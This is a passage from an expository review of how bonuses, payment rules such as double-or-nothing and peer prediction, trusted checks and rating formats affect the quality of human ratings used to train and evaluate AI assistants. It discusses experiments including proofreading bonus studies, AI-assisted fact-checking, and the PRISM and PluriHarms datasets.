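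Four of the fourteen schemes made pay depend on performance. In these, workers were either promised a reward for good work or threatened with a penalty for bad work, with quality measured against a known answer or by agreement with other workers. Of the four, only the penalty for disagreeing with others produced a significant improvement. Basing a pay policy on that result alone would be risky, because fourteen independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result by chance about half the time.

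Ho and colleagues think the bonuses in that experiment, $0.03 on top of a base payment of $0.30, were too small. In another proofreading experiment, they offered 451 workers either no bonus or a bonus of $0.05, $0.50 or $1. The $0.05 bonus made no clear difference, but across the whole range, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found. Most of the gain was already present at $0.50.

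By a rough calculation, a $0.05 bonus might be too little to pay for the extra time. Among proofreaders with no bonus, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found. If time alone explains that pattern, finding 1.3 more mistakes takes about three minutes, which is worth $0.31 at the researchers' target pay of $6 an hour. A $0.50 bonus covers that if the worker is fairly sure of getting it, but a $0.05 bonus does not.

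Very large bonuses can also hide the effect. Yin and colleagues, whose work Ho and colleagues discuss, offered bonuses of $0.04 to $0.32 on a base payment of $0.01 and found that the size of the bonus made no difference. Even the smallest bonus was four times the base payment, so it may already have led workers to try as hard as they could. Every group was offered a bonus, so the experiment could not show whether bonuses helped at all.

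The target also matters. Ho and colleagues tried four targets: finding at least five mistakes, or at least 25%, 75% or 100% of the mistakes other workers found. The 25% and 75% targets improved the work by similar amounts, although the result for 25% was less certain. The 100% target did not clearly help, perhaps because some workers thought they couldn't reach it and gave up.

The most surprising difference was between the targets of "five mistakes" and "25%". The articles contained 20 mistakes, so the two targets were almost the same, but workers with the 25% target found 1.9 more mistakes than those told to find five. The workers told to find five did slightly worse, on average, than workers with no bonus. They may have taken five as a sign of how much work was enough, although they did not stop reading any earlier. Workers with the 25% target could not know how many mistakes that meant,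 so they had a reason to keep looking.

### Tasks in which effort does not help

A bonus can improve work only on tasks that people do better when they try harder. Ho and colleagues call these tasks "effort-responsive" and suggest testing for this before offering a bonus, by running a small trial at fixed pay and checking whether workers who take longer produce better work. They applied this check to four tasks.

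| Task | Better work with more time? | Effect of a $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | 0.42 more found per minute | better work |
| Comparing pictures | 0.17 more correct pairs per minute | better work |
| Copying out handwriting | no clear link | no clear improvement |
| Transcribing speech with heavy accents | no clear link | no clear improvement |

The bonus may have failed for different reasons in the last two tasks. Workers without a bonus already copied 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, which left little room for improvement. On the harder of the two handwriting samples, the bonus group was slightly more accurate (93.5% against 92.3%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the speech task, workers without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right, which left much more room for improvement, but they probably could not make out the remaining words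 however often they listened.

The pattern supports the explanation, but there were only four tasks, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the time check shows only a correlation. Careful people may both take longer and find more mistakes, in which case paying a careless person to slow down would not bring the same gain. The link between time and quality still makes a bonus worth trying.

### A bonus for checking facts

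Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that a large bonus did not raise the overall accuracy of raters who checked an AI assistant's claims, even though extra effort seems likely to help with this work, since raters can always look for another source.

The raters, recruited through the research platform Prolific, judged whether single sentences from the answers Google's Gemini gave to real users were accurate. For the ground truth, the researchers used the majority verdict of three other raters with special training in fact-checking.

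Some raters had help from an AI fact-checker. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict and a confidence level. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs agreed. Different groups of raters saw different parts of the output. One group saw a "debate" made up of two outputs, an argument that the sentence was accurate and an argument that it was not.

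The main comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. Raters working alone judged 67.3% of these correctly. Showing raters search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, and no other kind of help clearly improved overall accuracy. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped raters when the verdict was right but made them less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

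Jain and colleagues then repeated three of these conditions with a bonus. Raters who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right earned an extra hour's pay. Accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.9% for raters working alone and fell from 73.3% to 72.4% for those with search results and quotations. It also fell slightly, from 69.8%, for those who also saw the reasoning and verdict. None of these changes was statistically significant.

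That result is weaker evidence against bonuses than it sounds. For raters working alone, the reported margin of error runs from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 8. The two assisted groups with a bonus also took part a week later than those without one, so something other than the bonus may have changed. Raters did respond to the offer by spending longer on each sentence.

The extra time may also have helped on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, which were harder for people too. On these, the bonus raised the accuracy of raters working alone from 61.4% to 67.1%. This result was barely statistically significant and was one of many comparisons, so it needs repeating. The bonus did not stop raters from trusting wrong verdicts. Raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on these sentences than raters working alone, even when offered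 the bonus.

The effect may have been small because the raters already had little reason to hurry, which left little carelessness for a bonus to correct. Jain and colleagues paid them by the hour, so finishing a sentence sooner did not increase their hourly earnings. They also instructed raters to put quality before quantity, explained why checking facts mattered, and required them to pass a short quiz before starting.

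The target may also have been too high. Someone who is right 67% of the time has about a 6% chance of reaching 80% over 36 ratings. Improving to 72%, a substantial gain, raises that chance to only about 17%. The real odds were probably better, because raters also saw sentences on which the fact-checker was more confident. Still, many may have doubted that trying harder would earn them the bonus.

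Raters' skill probably also limited their accuracy. In a later round with the same pool of raters, when many had more practice, those working alone without a bonus got 74.1% of the difficult sentences right, a gain of nearly 7 percentage points. The bonus had added fewer than 2. Weaker raters may have dropped out between rounds, so practice may not explain the whole gain. Still, the comparison suggests that knowing how to check a claim mattered more than having a reason to check it.

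### Knowing what earns the bonus

These results broadly fit the idea that a bonus works when extra effort improves the answer and the worker can tell what the employer will reward. A proofreader who notices "recieve" knows that it counts as an error, but a fact-checker can read three web pages and still not know whether the answer key lists the sentence as accurate.

Workers did better with a target of 25% than with a target of five mistakes, even though "five" is clearer. Knowing what kind of work earns the bonus seems to help, but workers may not need to know how much of it is required. Uncertainty about the amount can keep them working as long as the target seems within reach.

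None of these experiments tests the two conditions separately. A researcher could do so by showing half of the fact-checkers examples of how the answer key treats borderline claims, then offering a bonus to half of each group. If the explanation is right, the bonus should help more when workers have seen the examples. The examples might also improve accuracy without any bonus, as practice seems to have done.

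### How researchers choose and report pay

Such explanations are hard to test against earlier work because researchers often say little about how they set pay. In *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju reviewed 97 studies, published up to November 2023, in which crowd-workers made decisions with the help of AI. Of these, 83 mention base pay, 52 mention bonuses and eight don't mention incentives, but only 12 discuss how the incentives may have affected the results.

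Researchers usually set pay by rule of thumb, without giving a reason. A few cite a minimum wage or the platform's advice, and some run a trial to see how long the task takes. Bonuses vary even more. One study paid $1, plus $5 to anyone whose accuracy was above 65%, another paid $0.05 for each correct label, and a third added $0.05 for each right answer and deducted $0.02 for each wrong one. Some bonuses depend partly on luck, as when researchers pick one answer at random and pay $1 if it is correct. With 20 questions, each correct answer is then worth $0.05 on average.

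These arrangements give workers very different reasons to be careful. Extra effort always benefits someone paid per label, but under the 65% rule it gains nothing for someone confident of being well above the threshold. Two studies can reach different conclusions about raters because their payment rules differed, and a reader can notice this only if both report those rules in detail.

What researchers tell workers about pay matters as much as the pay itself, but only five of the 97 studies discuss it. In one, workers heard that at least the top half would earn $2 for thorough work, but the researchers paid everyone. The payment records would show a flat fee, even though the workers thought they were competing. This trick may raise effort once, but workers who discover it have less reason to believe the next promise.

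Kaur and colleagues reviewed studies of decision-making that used different tasks and outcomes. Some found an effect of incentives and others did not, and the review does not combine their results into an estimate of how much incentives matter. It therefore does not show how to set pay for rating AI assistants. Kaur and colleagues mainly recommend that researchers decide which behaviour they want to encourage before choosing an amount, and record their reasons.

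### A bonus for judging helpfulness

An employer collecting helpfulness ratings can easily ask workers to read both answers and choose the more helpful one, but can't easily check whether they have done so. In *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods*, Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018) distinguish objective questions, which have one correct answer, from partially subjective questions, which have several acceptable answers and at least one wrong one, and purely subjective questions, for which every answer is correct.

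Helpfulness is often partly subjective. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a brief or detailed reply to a request for travel advice is better, but neither should prefer a reply about the wrong country. An employer can use questions with clear answers like this as gold questions and pay workers a bonus for getting them right. The bonus encourages workers to read the replies, but not to think hard about the close cases, where it is most important to test a learned quality measure.

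The time check is also of limited use because it requires a score for the quality of each worker's ratings, and no such score exists for close cases. The employer could see whether slower workers agree with each other more, but agreement is evidence that ratings are reliable and doesn't show that they are valid.

Paying workers for agreeing with each other requires no answer key. In the proofreading experiments, a bonus based on the mistakes that other workers found worked well. But a spelling mistake is there whether or not anyone sees it, so a worker who looks harder will usually find more of the mistakes that others found. When workers rate helpfulness, one who looks harder can end up disagreeing with the majority.

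In the earlier example, a reply confidently states a false date. A worker who looks up the date finds the error but expects four out of five other workers to miss it and rate the reply as helpful. If the employer pays $0.10 for matching another worker chosen at random, the worker can expect to earn an average of $0.02 for an honest rating of "unhelpful" and $0.08 for a dishonest "helpful". A worker who never checked would also choose "helpful" and would save the time. The bonus therefore rewards the shared error and discourages the checking that the employer wanted. A larger bonus would make the problem worse, unless the payment rule gave workers a reason to report honest opinions that they expect most others not to share.

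## Payment rules meant to reward honest effort

When workers get a bonus for matching each other, someone who looks up a false date earns less than someone who lets it pass. Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules under which workers who only want to earn as much as possible will read carefully and report what they think. Some rules score workers on gold questions. Others compare workers with each other but give no credit for agreement that would have happened anyway. The support for these rules is mostly mathematical, and real workers may not respond as predicted, since bonuses have had mixed effects on accuracy in practice.

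### Double or nothing

Workers who earn a fixed amount per answer have a reason to answer questions they are unsure of. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, add an "I'm not sure" button and a payment rule that makes it worth using. The employer hides a few gold questions among the rest and chooses a threshold T, the lowest confidence at which an answer is still worth having. Pay depends only on the gold questions. It starts at a small amount, and then:

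- a correct answer multiplies it by 1/T
- a skipped question leaves it unchanged
- a wrong answer cuts it to zero.

With T at 50%, three gold questions and a maximum of $0.80, pay starts at $0.10 and doubles with each correct answer. A worker who gets two right earns $0.40 if they skip the third and nothing if they get it wrong.

To see why this makes workers skip at the right point, suppose a worker thinks their best answer to a question has probability p of being correct. If the question is gold, answering it multiplies their expected pay by

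p × (1/T) + (1 − p) × 0 = p/T

Skipping multiplies the payment by 1, so answering pays better on average exactly when p is above T. If the worker's chances of being right on different questions are independent, the other questions don't affect this choice, because they multiply the expected payment for both options by the same amount. The worker can't tell which questions are gold, so the same reasoning applies to all of them. A worker who answers also expects to earn the most by giving the answer that seems most likely, since it has the highest p.

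For example, a worker might be 90%, 60% and 40% confident on the three gold questions above. Answering the first two and skipping the third gives an expected payment of $0.10 × 1.8 × 1.2, or about $0.22. The expected payment falls to $0.17 if the worker answers all three, and to $0.18 if the worker answers only the first.

A gentler rule, under which one mistake doesn't lose everything, can produce the same threshold, but it pays people more for guessing. The employer could divide the maximum equally between the gold questions, then pay the full share for a correct answer, a fraction T of it for a skip and nothing for a wrong answer. Suppose each question has two options and T is 75%. (T has to be above 50% here, because a random guess is right half the time.) With three gold questions and a maximum of $0.80, someone guessing at random earns an average of $0.40 under the gentler rule and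 $0.10 under double or nothing.

Shah and Zhou prove that double or nothing is the only rule that both sets the threshold correctly and pays the minimum to someone who gets every attempted gold question wrong. A worker whose confidence is exactly T must be indifferent between answering and skipping, which means that

T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

By the second requirement, a worker who answers one question wrong and skips the rest earns the minimum, say zero. If the worker instead answers one of the skipped questions, the right-hand side is zero, and since pay can't be negative, both amounts on the left must also be zero. Repeating this step shows that one wrong answer reduces the pay to zero, however many other answers are right.

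Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, ranging from labelling images to recognising speech. For each task, 35 workers received a fixed amount per correct answer and could not skip questions, 35 worked under double or nothing, and 35 used a version with several confidence levels. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, usually at the same or lower total cost. Because skipping leaves fewer answers per question, the researchers also compared majority votes among 3 to 11 workers in the five multiple-choice tasks. The votes were more accurate under double or nothing in most cases, often with half the errors or fewer.

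These results support using the skip button and payment rule together more than they support the exact payment formula. No group had a skip button with ordinary pay, so the button alone may explain part of the gain. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and don't expect workers to fully understand a payment rule after a handful of tasks. They also wouldn't expect moderately different payment amounts to change the results much.

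All the questions had one correct answer, such as whether a picture shows the Golden Gate Bridge. If an employer used the payment rule for rating assistants, workers would skip pairs that are close in quality. This would make the test of a learned quality measure easier, as dropping ties does.

Gold questions have practical weaknesses too. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) points out that they are costly to prepare and use up workers' time on questions whose answers the employer already has. Workers who compare their questions can identify the ones many of them received, and then be careful only on those.

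### Paying raters for agreement

Peer prediction replaces the answer key with other workers' answers. The simplest version pays two raters whenever they match, which invites both to call every reply "good". Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove that temptation by subtracting the agreement that the two raters' habits would produce anyway. In the form that Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, give, the score for one reply is

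score = (1 if the raters match, otherwise 0) − [g₁g₂ + (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)]

Here g₁ and g₂ are the shares of other replies that the first and second rater called "good". The employer calculates these shares from replies that only one of the two has rated, so the term in square brackets estimates how often their ratings would match if they were looking at different replies. The employer then multiplies the score by an amount of money and adds the result to a base payment.

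Suppose 80% of replies are good and a careful rater judges 90% of both good and poor replies correctly. Two careful raters judging the same reply match 82% of the time, because both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. Each calls 74% of replies "good", so on different replies they would match 0.74² + 0.26², or about 62%, of the time. Their average score is the difference between these two rates, about 0.20.

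| Raters | Match on the same reply | Match on different replies | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 82% | 62% | 0.20 |
| One careful, one always says "good" | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Both always say "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The score, which determines a rater's pay, is the numerator of Cohen's kappa. A rater who ignores the replies earns zero on average, whatever the other rater does. If the money at stake is large enough to cover the effort, careful and honest rating by both raters is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no other equilibrium pays the raters more. Liu and Chen note that one other equilibrium pays the same, in which everyone swaps "good" and "poor" and so matches just as often. Raters are unlikely to do this by accident, and an employer who knows the correct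 ratings for a few replies would notice.

The rule also helps a worker who checks dates. Suppose a fifth of replies contain a false date, the rest have no faults, and every other worker notices a false date one time in five. Someone who checks every reply and rates honestly matches another worker 84% of the time, compared with an expected 77.6%, so they score 0.064 on average, while someone who approves everything scores zero.

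But 0.064 points is a small reward. If checking a reply takes a minute and the worker values that minute at $0.20, a full point has to be worth more than $3 for checking to be worthwhile. The employer has to offer more per point when fewer workers notice a problem. If no other worker notices false dates, reporting one earns nothing, however much a point is worth.

### Agreeing on length instead of quality

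Raters can agree more easily by judging something other than quality. Suppose half the replies are long, length is unrelated to quality, and both raters approve the long replies and reject the short ones without reading them. They always match when rating the same reply. Because each approves half the replies, they would match 50% of the time when rating different replies, so their average score is 0.50. That is more than twice what the careful raters earn.

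Even if they never made a mistake, two careful raters would earn less than two who go by length. They would earn only 0.32, because when 80% of replies are good, their ratings of two different replies would still match 68% of the time. The rule pays most for judgements that divide the replies evenly, as length does here. If one rater switches to reading carefully while the other still goes by length, they agree no more often than chance predicts, and the careful rater earns zero.

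Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that the problem extends well beyond this rule. Earlier proofs that honesty pays best assumed that each rater has only one piece of information about each item. But raters may also have a cue that takes little effort to notice. In the paper's running example, students grade each other's essays, and a quick glance reveals the length, the formatting and some of the grammatical errors. When raters have such a cue, no rule based only on their reports can guarantee that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium, unless its designer knows in advance how the raters' impressions are related.

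The proof relies on the fact that this kind of payment rule uses only the raters' reports. If judging length and judging quality produce the same pattern of reports, raters earn the same money either way. Judging quality takes effort, so every rater is better off if they all judge length.

The theorem establishes that a cue beats honesty in some situations, but not necessarily in every task. It also doesn't establish whether strangers who can't talk to each other would choose the same cue. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested a similar question on Mechanical Turk, using an older peer-prediction rule. In a Halloween story, each player secretly received one of two kinds of sweet from the same house and told a clown which kind it was. The clown then paid each player according to everyone's claims. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds, with a $1.00 base payment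 and a bonus of $0.10 to $1.50.

Under one such rule, a player could expect $0.91 if everyone was honest but $1.50 if everyone always claimed one particular sweet. When uninformative claims paid better, most players converged on them, although they could communicate only by seeing a summary of earlier claims. The researchers also tried rules that made repeating the same claim unprofitable or no longer an equilibrium, and players stopped repeating it but did not become honest. Most players told the truth consistently when their pay did not depend on peer prediction.

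The experiment probably overstates the danger for ordinary rating work. The instructions told players they could claim either sweet, and the same few people played together repeatedly, whereas raters usually don't see each other's answers. Honesty also took no effort in the game, so the experiment couldn't test whether peer prediction makes people work harder. Gao, Mao and colleagues also describe more favourable evidence from a survey by John and colleagues (2012), in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when a different peer-prediction rule rewarded honesty.

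### Checks by trusted reviewers

An employer can stop raters from coordinating on length by comparing some of their ratings with those of a trusted reviewer who reads the replies. Dasgupta and Ghosh had already shown that careful honesty is essentially the only equilibrium under their rule if there is any chance that one of the raters on each item is honest and more accurate than a coin toss. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown ask how many checks an employer needs, and whether peer prediction reduces that number.

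One paper compares two payment arrangements. Both score a checked rating on its agreement with the reviewer, but one pays a peer-prediction score for unchecked ratings and the other pays a flat amount. Under mild assumptions, flat pay never needs more checks than any of the general-purpose peer-prediction rules the authors knew of, even though peer prediction uses more information.

In the earlier example, suppose a full point is worth $1, careful reading costs a worker $0.05 per reply, and the reviewer is always right. If the employer scores checked ratings by the same formula, a careful rater earns an average of $0.256 per checked rating, and a rater who goes by length earns nothing. If the employer pays a flat rate for the other ratings, careful reading is worthwhile, whatever the other raters do, once the employer checks about 20% of ratings (0.05/0.256 ≈ 0.195).

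If unchecked ratings earn the peer-prediction score instead, raters who judge by length still earn $0.50 on each one. Raters earn more by all reading honestly only once the employer checks about 63% of ratings. Peer prediction makes things worse here because the checks have to outweigh the reward the employer pays for agreement about length.

The employer can check fewer ratings by offering a larger bonus per point. At $5 a point, checking 4% of ratings is enough, and the average bonus per rating stays at $0.05. Workers would then need to believe in a large bonus that they seldom receive. Flat pay with occasional checks has at least been used in practice. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that their own peer-grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

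Employers who want to keep peer prediction could instead buy trusted answers only when they suspect collusion. In *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd*, Dong, Li and Wang (2021) train a program to set workers' pay and decide when to consult an expensive trusted source. They point out that if all workers collude, nobody can detect it from the reports alone. Their method worked well under frequent collusion in tests on four real datasets, but the strategic workers in those tests were simulated.

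### Checking through a hierarchy

Checking even 4% of ratings becomes a lot of work as the crowd grows, because the number of checks grows with the number of ratings. De Alfaro and colleagues propose a scheme that keeps the supervisor's work constant. They arrange workers in layers below the supervisor. Each worker shares one item with every worker directly below, and a worker whose answer differs from that of the person above pays a penalty.

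Suppose everyone has ten people directly below them. The supervisor reviews one item from each of the ten workers in the top layer, who are careful because they know the supervisor will check them. The 100 workers in the next layer are careful because they know careful people will check their work, and the same applies to each layer below. Four layers hold 11,110 workers, but the supervisor still reviews only ten items. If the employer wanted several ratings of the shared items anyway, nobody repeats work just to check it.

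De Alfaro and colleagues prove that large enough penalties can keep the incentive from weakening in lower layers. The incentive holds even if the supervisor occasionally makes mistakes and some workers are less able, as long as there are enough able ones. Workers must know their layer in advance. Otherwise, each of the 11,110 workers would face less than a 0.1% chance of a check by the supervisor, and they could all judge by length with little risk.

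The scheme suits tasks with answers that another person can verify, such as whether a message is spam. For grades and other numerical ratings, the penalty is proportional to the square of the difference between the two workers' numbers. A worker minimises that penalty by reporting what they expect the person above to say, which is the same as their own best estimate only when careful workers differ just by random error. If they also differ in taste, a worker who prefers short replies but knows that the person above likes detail would do best to reward detail, and the supervisor's taste would spread through the crowd. The employer might mistake the resulting agreement for evidence that users want detail.

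### Rules for preference data

In preference data for language models, workers choose between replies instead of calling each one good or poor. This makes it easier to stop workers from earning agreement by always giving the same answer, because the employer can shuffle the order of the replies so that neither "A" nor "B" is the usual answer.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, return to simple matching, with no subtraction. Each worker ranks several items, and pay rises with the number of pairs that the worker and a randomly chosen peer put in the same order. If workers perceive the same underlying quality with independent noise, as in the noisy-choice model, a worker who thinks A is better than B should expect a peer to agree more often than not. Honest ranking then gives a worker at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of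 pay as any other ranking, so the rule suits cautious workers as well as those who care only about their average earnings.

The proof assumes that neither of the difficulties discussed above occurs. It requires workers' errors to be independent, but a worker who spots a false date in an attractive reply knows that peers will probably prefer that reply. It also guarantees that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium only if workers can't coordinate on an outside ordering of the items, but raters could all rank the replies by length and match perfectly.

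The researchers tested the rule on simulated rankings and on SUSHI, an existing dataset of people's preferences. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, had earlier designed a rule for workers who each compare only one pair, and also tested it on existing datasets. No raters were paid under the rule being tested in either case, so the results can't show what raters would do if they had a reason to exploit it.

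*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers what a company can check when careful people disagree. In its model, an inattentive rater chooses between two replies at random, and an attentive one answers like a random member of the population. If 70% of people prefer reply A in each pair, an attentive rater will agree with an expert who has an independent opinion 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 50% for an inattentive rater. The company would need roughly 150 checks to distinguish a gap that small clearly from chance. Trusted reviewers are therefore much less useful here than for replies that are plainly good or poor.

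How the company turns those checks into pay also matters. Liu and colleagues compare a bonus for reaching a pass mark with pay that rises steadily with the measured quality of a rater's work. Both fall short of what the company could achieve by observing quality directly, but the shortfall shrinks faster with more checks when pay rises with quality. By their formulas, going from 100 to 400 checks cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its size under that scheme and to a little under half under the pass mark. They derive these results mathematically for large numbers of checks and illustrate them with existing preference data.

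One proposal for reducing the number of checks is to test whether a rater's answers are consistent with each other instead of with an expert's. This allows for differences in taste and exposes raters who answer at random. But someone who always picks the longer reply is perfectly consistent and would look like an ideal rater. The company could still catch that person by comparing their choices with an expert's, or by including pairs in which the longer reply is clearly worse.

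## How the rating scale and a repeated question change the answer

When a company checks whether a rater's answers are consistent, the result depends partly on how it asks the questions. The same person may score reply A above reply B, then choose B when the two appear side by side. They may also score the same reply differently when they see it again.

In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover collected ratings of assistant answers both as scores from 1 to 7 and as direct choices between two answers. The order implied by the scores disagreed with the direct choice about 60% of the time, for both human and AI raters. People tended to give higher scores to answers packed with information, but cared more about accuracy when choosing between two. Some of the disagreement may come from ties, since two answers can both deserve a 5 even though a reader would prefer one of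 them.

The format also affected which assistants looked best. Assistants trained on direct choices beat those trained on scores when the final test used direct choices, but not when it used scores. A learned quality measure could therefore pass or fail depending on the format of the ground-truth ratings.

### Four rating formats

Suppose an employer wants to know how a worker would order four answers to the same question. Four answers form six pairs.

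| Format | Decisions needed | Pairs put in order | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled points, such as 1 to 5 | 4 | up to 6, with many ties | differences between answers with the same label |
| Slider from 0 to 100 | 4 | up to 6, with few ties | little, but small gaps may be random error |
| Choice within each pair | 6 | 6 | how much better one answer is, and whether either is good |
| Best and worst of the four | 2 | 5 | the order of the middle two, the size of the gaps, and whether any is good |

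Labelled points are easy to understand, and fewer points can be easier still. *Boomerang* (Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues, 2016) began with five points for ratings between workers and employers, but switched to three after workers said this was clearer. Fewer points also mean more ties. Two answers picked at random will tie 20% of the time if a worker uses five labels equally often, and 50% of the time if the worker uses only the top two, also equally often.

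A slider avoids most ties. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it, so that people would not anchor on earlier numbers. Kirk and colleagues chose the slider because it records how strongly someone prefers an answer and researchers can turn scores into rankings but not the reverse. They concede that a slider takes more thought, adds noise to each person's ratings, and makes scores harder to compare between people.

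That noise can reverse a preference. Suppose the random error in the gap between two slider scores has a standard deviation of 15 points. If one answer is really 10 points better, the scores will rank the two in the wrong order about 25% of the time. Treating small gaps as ties removes some of these errors. Kirk and colleagues used a tie threshold of 5 points when they turned scores into wins and losses between models.

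Picking the best and worst of four answers takes only two decisions, but the worker has to read and remember all four. A format that combines comparison with scoring may be more reliable than scoring alone. In *RankME*, a 2018 paper on judging computer-generated text, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser had raters compare texts while scoring each on a continuous scale, and found the results more reliable than those of traditional rating methods.

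It is harder to say which format is fastest for rating assistants. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how harmful it would be for an assistant to help with each of 150 requests. They took a median of 65 minutes, or less than 26 seconds per request, since that time also covered 60 survey questions. PRISM participants took 70 minutes on average, but they also wrote their own messages. Neither project timed the same people on another format.

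### Raters who use the scale differently

One worker may give poor answers a 60 and excellent ones 100, while another uses the whole slider. Averaging their raw scores gives the second worker more influence. Researchers can correct for this with within-rater standardisation, which subtracts the rater's average from each score and divides the result by the rater's standard deviation.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
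|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A, raw | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Rater B, raw | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Either rater, standardised | −1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

After standardisation, the two raters agree exactly. The method works well if they have seen the same answers and differ only in how they use the slider. PRISM participants rated answers to their own questions, so a low average could mean that someone rates harshly or that the models gave that person poor answers, and standardising would remove both effects.

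In PluriHarms, everyone rated the same requests, so a difference between raters' averages must come from the raters, but it could still be a real difference in values. Someone who thinks assistants should stay away from anything illegal will give many high scores, and standardisation would make that person look like someone who merely avoids the low end of the slider.

Li and colleagues tried to give the scale a common meaning by fixing its ends with examples. A question about the weather in Seattle stood for 0, and a request for help with trafficking children stood for 100. Participants used their own values to place everything in between. The examples probably made the ends more comparable, but two people could still disagree about what a 50 means.

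Standardisation also can't recover a distinction that the rater never recorded. If a worker gives 100 to both a good answer and an excellent one, the two scores will still be equal after any adjustment.

### Rating inflation

Ratings lose information when people give nearly everything the top score. Gaikwad and colleagues describe this problem on crowd-work platforms, where employers and workers rate each other. Workers on Mechanical Turk often have approval rates above 97% regardless of the quality of their work. A bad rating can cost someone income and provoke a complaint, while the rater loses nothing by giving an undeserved good one.

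Gaikwad and colleagues designed Boomerang, a system in which ratings affect the person who gives them. When an employer rates a worker highly, that worker gets early access to the employer's next tasks, so an employer who inflates a poor worker's rating will probably get more poor work. Similarly, tasks from employers a worker rates highly move to the top of that worker's list.

To test the system, the researchers asked 35 employers to rate seven workers' results on each of three tasks. One group used ordinary ratings with three levels. In the other group, a top rating doubled a worker's chance of being selected for the next task, and a bottom rating halved it. Each employer then privately picked the best of three workers, ten times. The researchers counted how many of these choices the earlier ratings predicted, giving partial credit for ties. They ran a similar experiment in which 42 workers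 rated seven employers.

| | Ordinary ratings | Ratings with consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Top ratings by employers, out of 21 | 15.2 | 8.7 |
| Employers' choices predicted, out of 10 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Top ratings by workers, out of 7 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Workers' choices predicted, out of 10 | 4.5 | 5.6 |

Guessing would correctly predict 3.3 choices out of 10, so the employers' ordinary ratings contained very little information, partly because of inflation. If 15 of 21 ratings are top ratings, three picked at random will all be top ratings 34% of the time, and so won't show which worker the employer preferred. With nine top ratings, that happens only 6% of the time. Workers' ratings improved more even though their top ratings fell only slightly, so the consequences must also have made them rate more carefully.

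The experiment changed the wording as well as the consequences. Employers in the ordinary group could choose "I like this", while those in the other group read that a top rating would bring them more work from the person they rated. Whether you want to work with someone again is a more specific question than whether you like what they did, and that difference in wording may account for part of the gain.

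Rating an assistant involves less social pressure than rating a person, because a chatbot will not lose income or complain, but scores can still bunch near the top of the scale. When PRISM participants rated their favourite model on qualities such as factual accuracy, most scores were close to 100, partly because they had already preferred that model. In PRISM, the model with the highest score in the opening turn also continued the conversation, which gave participants a reason to rate honestly that workers rating a stranger's conversations do not have.

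### Responses without a stable preference

Changing the format or adding consequences can help people report an opinion, but only if they have one. Research on people who answer without one goes back at least to Converse (1964), who found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their later answers to the same questions. Later researchers found that adding an "I don't know" option changed survey results considerably.

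Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to assistant ratings. A greeting such as "Hi there!" probably produces non-attitudes, because few people care how good it is. A neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" is more likely to produce constructed preferences, which people form on the spot. The same rater may find the reply balanced when thinking about fairness and evasive when thinking about usefulness.

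Under the noisy-choice model, a person who picks reply A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, which is useful training data. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this interpretation for constructed preferences when the rater is weighing considerations that matter. They object to it when the rater has no preference, or when the answer depends on something irrelevant, such as which reply comes first. A rater who usually picks the first reply can appear to have a preference that a learned quality measure should not copy.

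Proposed checks on a rater's consistency include repeating an item later, rewording it without changing its meaning, and reversing the order of the replies. The employer can also check whether the rater takes similar positions on different items that involve the same value. Each check can expose a contradiction, but a contradiction alone doesn't show whether the rater was careless, found the form confusing, or had no opinion.

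### Looking for contradictions in existing data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such contradictions in PRISM and PluriHarms. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. They kept a pair if the same person had rated both items and the similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated an identical request twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points.

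| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average gap, in points | 23.7 | 16.3 |

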